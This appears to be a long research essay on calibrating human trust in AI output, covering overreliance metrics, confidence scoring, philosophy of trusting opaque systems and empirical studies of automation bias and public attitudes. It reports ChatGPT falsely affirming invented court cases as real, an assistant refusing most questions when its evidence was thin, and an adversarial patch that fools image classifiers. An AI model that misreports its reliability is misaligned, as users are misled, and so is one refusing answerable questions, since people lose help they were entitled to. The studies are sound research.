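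Engineers met this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed. Lee and See reviewed the engineers' research in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

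When a reader accepts or rejects an AI's claims one at a time, two rates measure these mistakes:

overreliance rate = P(accept | AI wrong)

underreliance rate = P(reject | AI right)

The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong claims that the reader accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right claims that the reader rejects.

Suppose an AI makes 200 claims and gets 180 right. Reader A accepts 171 of the right claims and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Reader A's overall acceptance rate of 93.5% is close to the AI's 90% accuracy, so their trust looks about right on average, but they have missed 80% of the errors. Reader B accepts the same number of right claims but only four of the wrong ones.

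| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted, of 180 | 171 | 171 |
| Wrong claims accepted, of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of all claims accepted | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 5% |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the accepted claims | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Both readers accept claims at nearly the rate the AI gets them right, so a test of average calibration would barely distinguish them. But the claims Reader A accepts are only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the full set. Reader A accepted 187 claims, including 16 errors, while accepting 187 at random would have let through 18 or 19.

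Lee and See use the related term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust varies with what the machine can do. They add that trust should be specific to the task and the moment, so a scientist should reassess their trust when the developer replaces the model.

### Scoring a model's confidence

Reader A would do better if the AI attached an accurate probability to each claim. There are two common ways to score such probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be the case:

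Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A claim stated with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that always stated 50% would score 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are right:

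ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of claims in group k. If a model states 95% for a group of claims and only 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 25 percentage points.

A model can have a perfect ECE and still be no help in deciding what to check. If one model assigns 90% confidence to each of the same 200 claims and 180 are right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the 20 errors. Another model might assign 98% to 150 of the claims, of which 147 are right, and 66% to the other 50, of which 33 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but a reader who checks only those 50 claims will examine 17 of the 20 errors. Unlike ECE, the Brier score differs between the two models, at 0.090 for the first and 0.071 for the second.

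Language models have tended to be overconfident. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* notes that they often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, cite a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence clustered near certainty regardless of their accuracy. They also discuss MetaMedQA, a 2025 test of whether models notice when none of the answers offered to a medical question is correct. Models that scored well on ordinary medical questions did not reliably do well on this task.

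The models in these studies are out of date, and current ones may be better calibrated. A department can check this for its own work by recording a few hundred answers with their stated confidence, then comparing that confidence with accuracy once it knows which answers were right. Karnatak and colleagues recommend relying on signals other than stated confidence, such as the quality of the retrieved sources and whether those sources agree. Another signal is whether the meaning of the answer changes when the same question is asked several times. That would expose a guess, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

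A model can also decline to answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant that answers policy questions from a fixed collection of reports and has had more than 2,200 professional users in 116 countries. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA-AI declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users concluded it was weak. With more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and a refusal became a useful sign that evidence was missing. Karnatak led the paper on AVA-AI, so this is an insider's account, but it makes sense that people learn little from a warning they see half the time.

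### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, q the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − q)L, plus the cost c. The check is therefore worth making when

p × q × L > c

Suppose a briefing gives the year a charity was founded, and there is a 5% chance that the year is wrong. If a wrong year would cause £20 of trouble and looking it up would catch nine errors in ten, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × £20 = £0.90. An official should skip the check if it takes £2 of their time.

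Suppose a ministry is setting a limit for a chemical in drinking water, and an AI system has summarised a study as finding no risk to infants. Suppose also that the summary has a 2% chance of being wrong, that reading the original study would expose an error seven times in ten, and that a wrong limit would do £2 million of harm. Checking the study is then worth 0.02 × 0.7 × £2,000,000 = £28,000, so if a specialist charges £400 to read it, the ministry should pay. At that price, the ministry could reasonably skip the check only if the chance of error were below about 1 in 3,500, and few people could know that about any AI system.

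The value of q depends on the kind of error. If most of the risk is that the AI misread a real study, a quick search for the title might have a q of only 0.05. The search would still be worth £2,000, far more than it costs, but 95% of the risk would remain. An official who has made a cheap check should therefore apply the rule again to the remaining risk.

The rule also helps explain why people check too little. The official or contractor spends the time (c), while most of the loss (L) falls on the public. The contractor's own loss may be a partial refund and some bad publicity, so a check worth £28,000 to the country may not seem worth £400 to the firm. A department can correct this by requiring the check in the contract or making the contractor bear more of the loss.

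Karnatak and colleagues apply similar reasoning to software design. They propose "calibrated friction", in which a system slows its user down more when relying on the output is riskier. A well-supported answer to a minor question could appear immediately, while a thinly supported claim in a policy draft might require the user to open the source first. They warn that friction can backfire if it directs attention to the wrong thing. A reader who pauses to study a badly calibrated confidence score may be more misled than one who ignores it.

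### What a non-expert can go on

All of this requires an estimate of p, and a reader who can't judge the claim must base that estimate on evidence about the source. Hardwig thought a layman's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice choosing between two rival experts can have good reasons for preferring one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. Some of these are weaker evidence when the expert is an AI.

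A novice who can follow an expert's argument may be persuaded by its content. Usually some of the premises are beyond the novice, who can then judge only how well the expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman thinks speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because a coached witness can have both. A chatbot answers quickly and smoothly on nearly any subject, whether or not it is right, so its manner is almost no evidence that it is right. Its arguments help only as far as the reader can check them, for instance by opening the passage behind each claim.

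**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and then expert Y does too. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A slavish follower's agreement adds no evidence for a guru's claim, because the follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong. Suppose one chatbot repeats another's claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, raising a probability of 80% to about 86%. Because models share many errors, agreement between them is often weaker evidence than it seems.

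**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their methods. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a score on a benchmark or professional examination, but the score supports fewer conclusions. A person who passes a medical examination has usually also trained with patients and learned when to ask for help, while MetaMedQA suggests that a model can do well on the questions without being able to detect when one is beyond its ability. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) warns that scientists have often taken markers of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they don't suit. Lee thinks AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this.

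**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who funded research. Finding out who sells a chatbot is just as easy, but it rarely helps in choosing one, since nearly all the popular chatbots come from companies with commercial interests. Who sells the chatbot matters more for certain questions. For example, an official drafting rules for AI companies has a good reason not to rely on one company's model to summarise the evidence.

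Goldman suggests that a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. Someone whose predictions repeatedly come true must know something, even if onlookers have no idea how that person makes them.

Track records are in some ways better evidence about AI than about people. A department can ask a model 300 test questions in an afternoon, but it can't do that with a professor before each consultation. If the model gets all 300 right, its error rate is unlikely to be above about 1%, because a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of answering them all correctly. This holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones, the model hasn't already seen the answers in training, and the developer doesn't change the model afterwards.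 Many policy questions are also never settled by a later event. For example, a ministry may never find out whether its limit for a chemical was too high.

### Trust when nobody understands the instrument

Goldman asks whom to believe, while Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, asks whether trust is even the right attitude to take to AI. The paper starts from the view, shared by many philosophers of science, that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and that this is acceptable because those colleagues are answerable for what they do. Trust in this sense has a moral side that reliance lacks, since a colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted her in a way that a broken thermometer does not.

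Scientists use instruments they don't understand, such as telescopes and scanners. This is usually considered harmless because somebody else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it, and the user is trusting that person. Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement because their calculations are too fast and complicated for any human, including the people who built them, to follow all the steps that matter. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how the system reaches its results. Scientists then depend on the system as they would on a colleague, even though it can't be held accountable like one.

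As an example of what can go wrong, Koskinen describes a small printed patch that looks like a colourful jumble to people but makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked plausible.

One objection is that people are opaque too, since no one can inspect the workings of a colleague's brain. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI's output may be unusually demanding, and perhaps too demanding. On Koskinen's account, however, a scientist must publicly justify an idea with evidence that others can examine, no matter how she arrived at it. An opaque model's output may have no such justification, only a rough reconstruction of what the model did.

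**The reliabilist reply.** Another group of philosophers would drop the demand for understanding altogether. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general. On this view, a good record can justify believing an opaque system's results. Durán and Formanek don't rely on the record alone, however. They name four sources of evidence that a system is reliable:

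- tests of whether the program works as designed and matches the world
- tests of whether its results survive small changes in the inputs or assumptions
- its history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

Koskinen accepts that this is a good description of how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that it leaves out responsibility, because even a reliable system isn't answerable to anyone.

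Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, are more sympathetic to reliabilism but find two gaps in it. First, they argue that reliability can't belong to the machine alone, because a belief also depends on how a person reads the output. If a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Similarly, in the example of the 200 claims, both readers use the same AI, but Reader A's beliefs are 91.4% accurate and Reader B's are 97.7% accurate.

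They also point out that reliabilism doesn't specify how reliable is reliable enough, and argue that the answer depends on the moral stakes. This fits the rule for checking, in which the error rate a reader can tolerate falls as the possible loss rises. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users, and the public, can't assess reliability for themselves and will need independent certifiers to do it for them. This adds a link to Hardwig's chain of experts, since people then need reasons to trust the certifier.

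Reliabilism seems to give the better answer to whether one should believe a claim. If a system had been right 10,000 times on similar questions, it would be odd to reject its answer merely because nobody could follow its arithmetic. Koskinen's argument is stronger on what should happen when the system is wrong. However good the system's record, an institution that relies on AI still needs a person who will answer for the result, whether by apologising, correcting the document or losing their job.

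The disagreement also matters less for some uses of AI than for others. Koskinen agrees that opacity does no harm when an AI suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test it by other means. Readers can treat an AI summary of twenty studies the same way, because they can check it against the studies. They can also treat a computer-checked proof this way, since the checking program verifies each step however the AI found it. The problem remains where no independent check is practical, as when a model forecasts the effects of a policy and its users have little to judge it by except its record.

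### Two frameworks from 2026

The accept-and-reject rates at the start of this section record what readers do, but not whether they have good reasons. Karnatak and colleagues point out that one reader may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it merely because the interface makes accepting easy. Both get the same score, but the second has no protection when the AI is wrong. Their framework therefore sets three conditions a system must meet before a particular person is justified in relying on a particular output.

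The system must show epistemic humility, meaning that it makes its limits clear. For example, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Better calibration in the first answer would not have been enough, because the system also had to keep expressing uncertainty when the user asked for reassurance.

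Users must also be able to inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. A list of citations doesn't guarantee this. In a test published in 2025, three commercial legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that did not support their claims.

The third condition is that the system not discount people's knowledge because of who they are. Karnatak and colleagues cite IatroBench, a 2026 test that presented the same clinical problems as coming from either a patient or a doctor. The five models in this comparison gave the doctor fuller guidance. In public consultations, a model would fail this condition if it treated a consultant's report on flooding as evidence but filed a farmer's account of the same flood under "personal stories".

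Karnatak and colleagues insist that a system must meet all three conditions, and that a high score on one can't make up for failing another. They sensibly warn against a single "trustworthiness score", since a good average could hide a serious fault. But the third condition may not belong in every case. A chemist looking up a boiling point seems justified in relying on an accurate, well-sourced answer even if the same system treats other users unfairly. The unfairness would be a good reason to fix the system, but it wouldn't make the chemist's belief less reasonable.

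*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, looks further ahead, to AI systems that pursue questions with little human direction and exchange findings with one another. It asks for three properties in such systems:

- **Competence**, which experts would test in each field before the system comes into wide use. The tests should cover whether it can keep its knowledge up to date and distinguish established fact from speculation.
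- **Falsifiability**, meaning that the system should set out its evidence and state what would show its conclusion to be wrong.
- **Virtuous behaviour**, such as admitting ignorance and revising a conclusion when the evidence changes.

Falsifiability would help most with Koskinen's problem, because it would give other people something public to examine, but it is hard to achieve. The paper acknowledges that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible story composed after the fact, and that methods for tracing what happens inside a model may not work on the largest ones. Long explanations can even increase overreliance, because some readers take any explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

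The Google researchers also propose changes outside the models. One is signed records of which system produced a claim and on whose authority. Another is "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of scientific and historical material that people have vetted and protected. Signed records would make it easier to trace an error to its source but, as the researchers note, would not show whether a claim is true. The scheme would also need most developers to join, and the records could expose users to surveillance.

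Neither framework includes thresholds. Karnatak and colleagues leave these to each institution, and the Google paper calls for public bodies to set them. A department that adopted either framework would have to define measures, such as the share of its staff who can trace a claim to the supporting passage within ten minutes, or the share of planted errors they catch.

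## How people rely on AI output in practice, and what changes it

Researchers measure overreliance by putting known errors into an AI's answers and counting how many the reader misses. Most of the good experiments have tested doctors, because a medical case can have an agreed diagnosis to score against. Policy questions seldom have an agreed answer, and experiments on officials are rare.

One older study does concern government work. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants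 were members of the public rather than soldiers or analysts, but the pattern suggested that teaching people about AI would help, though later trials on doctors are less encouraging.

### When the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

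| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, and no hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how wrong suggestions affect radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

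In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary answers, and the other half could consult answers to which the researchers had added errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

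The total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI that reads slides of lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing its answer, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Pathologists' accuracy improved more often than it declined.

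People are also slow to notice that an adviser is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 hard two-choice questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot did no better than the always-wrong one, persuading them 38% of the time compared with 48%.

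The researchers chose questions that people find difficult and told the chatbot to argue its side, whereas no one argues for an ordinary hallucination. At least the first experiment used psychology students. Still, the result is bad news for policy work, where people often learn the correct answer years later or never. In another experiment, which did give feedback, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

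Some people follow AI advice they don't believe. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports pilot sessions in which people carried out cybersecurity policy tasks, such as setting rules for passwords and antivirus software, with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. One participant took bad antivirus advice because they weren't an expert and liked getting a straight answer. Another lost all trust after two bad answers. The sessions involved only a few people, but the quotation in the title fairly describes how someone can rely on advice without trusting it.

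### When people ignore a right answer

Relying too little on AI can do as much harm as relying on it too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors who had it must have left much of its help unused.

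Some of that may have been due to poor questioning rather than distrust, since a doctor who enters only part of the case gets a worse answer. But underreliance does more harm as models improve, and current models are far better than GPT-4.

### Friendly chatbots and false health advice

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how far people believe it. They told 477 adults that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. For some participants the assistant made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, as Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help* describes. For others it replied instantly and impersonally. People trusted the chatty version more. Liao and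 Sundar argue that conversation suppresses a common assumption that machines are rigid and can't make subjective judgements.

The effect may not be specific to AI. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland the same true and false health claims, presented as an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants found the false claims more credible in the conversation and the forum post than in the article. Dialogue between two people apparently makes readers less sceptical in a similar way.

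*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports that tone made little difference to the 115 people surveyed. This may not contradict the previous finding, because the survey compared confident with tentative wording, not chatty with impersonal, and participants thought the chatbots sounded confident either way. The design was also weaker, since each scenario used a fixed combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers. Participants did notice accuracy, with 62% to 87% agreeing with each piece of accurate advice and 11% to 36% with each inaccurate piece. The 36% was for advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be serious.

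People rarely check chatbots' health advice, but many don't follow it either. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that only 12 of the 63 survey respondents who had used chatbots for health information had cross-checked it, and 30 had followed it. Both shares were lower than for search engines.

### How researchers check as they go

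Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers explore a topic with AI tools, including Elicit and the paper-finding tool Research Rabbit. The researchers thought aloud during sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Eleven of them had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking, because an answer that looked well grounded might not be. Seven complained that the tools' answers sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed. One neuroscience student said that some citations were probably real but unrelated to the topic.

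Eight of the 15 participants went back to verifying names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes checking the same detail repeatedly. Ten reserved AI for low-stakes tasks. All 15 used shortcuts, such as trusting a paper because they knew its author. Relying on a familiar author works for real papers but is a poor way to catch fabricated references, which tend to name prominent researchers.

The participants knew someone was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual. Most were doctoral students, many of whom had learned to do research before AI tools were common. The study is better evidence of what careful checking involves than of how many scientists do it.

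### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let readers check the reasoning and reject an answer that doesn't follow. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The rest saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

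Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helped doctors spot its errors, but their figures give limited support for this. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), and much of the benefit may have come from these better answers. When the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit, although this also removed many of the cases where it might have mattered.

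The ranked list did worst. Doctors followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks as though somebody has already considered them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another trial, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Explanations also take time to read. In the radiology trial, step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times the length of answers without explanations. Explanations seem most worthwhile when the reader knows enough to find a faulty step.

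### Expressed uncertainty

If a model said how sure it was, readers could save their checking for the doubtful answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty gets through to readers. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but readers normally see only its words. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers scored both the readers and the models' internal probabilities by

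AUC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

where the two answers are picked at random. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models more accurate than they were.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' judgements were noticeably more accurate. This was a reanalysis rather than a new trial, and the models are long out of date, but matching the wording to the model's confidence probably still helps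 readers judge its answers.

A few words of doubt take almost no time to read, but they can cause underreliance, because people will discount a right answer if the model wrongly expresses doubt about it. General warnings seem to have less effect. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon made no difference to trust.

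### Links to sources

Links work only if people open them. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button for checking whether evidence supported a chatbot's answer. Some had to click it before going on, and others could choose whether to. The remaining participants saw either a warning icon alone or nothing. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and that about half of those who had a choice clicked it.

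People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. But because the chatbot's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or makes them doubt everything. To find out, researchers would need to include true answers and count how often people rejected them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is difficult to verify. A link to the paragraph that supports a claim is therefore much more useful than a link to a 60-page report. It also reduces the time readers need to check the claim, which is the main drawback of asking them to check sources.

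### Making people answer first

Readers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Having the first answer on record also makes it possible to measure the harm done by wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes counting the cases in which someone starts with the right answer and then abandons it for the AI's wrong one.

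*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, is the best-known early test of ways to reduce overreliance on AI. It compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, including one in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. The designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance, but people disliked the ones that reduced it most.

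Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer isn't enough alone to keep people from being misled. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had already answered and rated their confidence, yet the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded many of them. The order may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

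This remedy takes the most time, because the person has to do the work before getting any help. For a long literature review, that would defeat the purpose of using AI. An official could instead apply it to the few judgements that matter most, by noting what the main study shows before reading the AI's summary of it.

### Training and feedback

Training should tell people what kinds of mistakes to expect from AI. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training, but all of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 of its doctors received AI training.

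Feedback has better evidence behind it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the correct answers relied much less on the bad chatbot but still accepted most of the good one's advice. Participants began with high trust and lowered it only when they saw mistakes. A department could do the same by mixing questions with known answers into its staff's ordinary work and showing them the results. But this feedback mainly teaches people how reliable the system is on average rather than which answers to check.

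### Can people who delegate still check?

All these remedies work only if the reader can recognise an error. When people without specialist knowledge overruled the AI in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. Expertise helped in the mammogram experiment, where very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions more than twice as often as beginners.

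If using AI weakens that expertise, overreliance could increase even if the tools stay the same. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

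The result is hard to dismiss because these were experienced doctors doing real work. But the study did not randomly assign them to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from judging whether a study supports a claim. The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* provide stronger evidence of causation.

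The design of an AI tool seems to matter a great deal for people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the loss. A doctoral student learning to read papers might similarly benefit from a tool that points to the relevant passage and leaves her to work out what it shows.

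## What the public thinks of AI-assisted science and policy

Surveys about "trust in AI" may ask about AI systems, the scientists who build them, scientists who use them in other research, or governments that use them. The same person can reasonably give different answers to these questions. For example, someone might think that chatbots often make things up and that their developers are reckless, but still want cancer researchers to use AI and tax officials to avoid it.

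### AI systems and the scientists who build them

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 49% agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 26% agreed that it can distinguish true from false. Around 74% knew that even a definitive answer might be wrong, and 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. These responses give a fairly accurate picture of AI as often useful but in need of checking.

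People express more trust in chatbots when asked whose interests the chatbots serve. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes global research by the Collective Intelligence Project, in which 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports that in a later Collective Intelligence Project survey, almost 40% expected an AI system to weigh their interests more fairly than a person would, while about 31% preferred the person. These answers may reflect distrust of politicians as much as trust in AI. A chatbot that seems to serve its user's interests can also get the facts wrong.

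Americans think less well of the scientists who develop AI than of scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of the two groups on a five-point scale. In 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was larger for trustworthiness, at 2.97 compared with 3.56. People worried most about unintended consequences. AI scientists' ratings had not improved since 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips* reports that 42% of respondents thought scientists could overcome human and political biases, but only 21% thought AI scientists could.

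So far, this distrust has little to do with party politics. In 2025, liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 0.28 points for AI scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general. The gap for climate scientists was 1.32 in 2023. None of these ratings measure how people view a biologist who uses AI to analyse her data.

### Scientists who use AI

In an early experiment on attitudes to scientists who use AI, published a few months after ChatGPT's release, Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 Americans about a distinguished researcher who delegated part of a project to either a PhD student with two years' experience or a language model such as ChatGPT. Participants in the study, *Judgements of research co-created by Generative AI*, rated five tasks, from generating ideas to analysing results, on a seven-point scale.

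Participants rated delegating to the model about one point lower than delegating to a student on whether it was morally acceptable, whether it would produce correct results, and whether people should trust the scientist with future projects. The effect sizes (the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of the ratings) were 0.78, 0.85 and 0.80, respectively. This means a randomly chosen participant from the student group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen one from the model group roughly seven times in ten.

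The ratings fell least for statistical analysis and most for testing and interpreting the theoretical framework. Only 38% of participants had ever used ChatGPT, and a careful PhD student was probably a better choice than the ChatGPT of 2023 for most of these tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the public was prejudiced against AI or what people would say about current models.

*Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a more recent, nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in Britain. The researchers preregistered the survey, recording their plan before they collected the data. Of the respondents, 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, but only 42% supported it for research involving generative AI. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less if the researchers had used generative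 AI.

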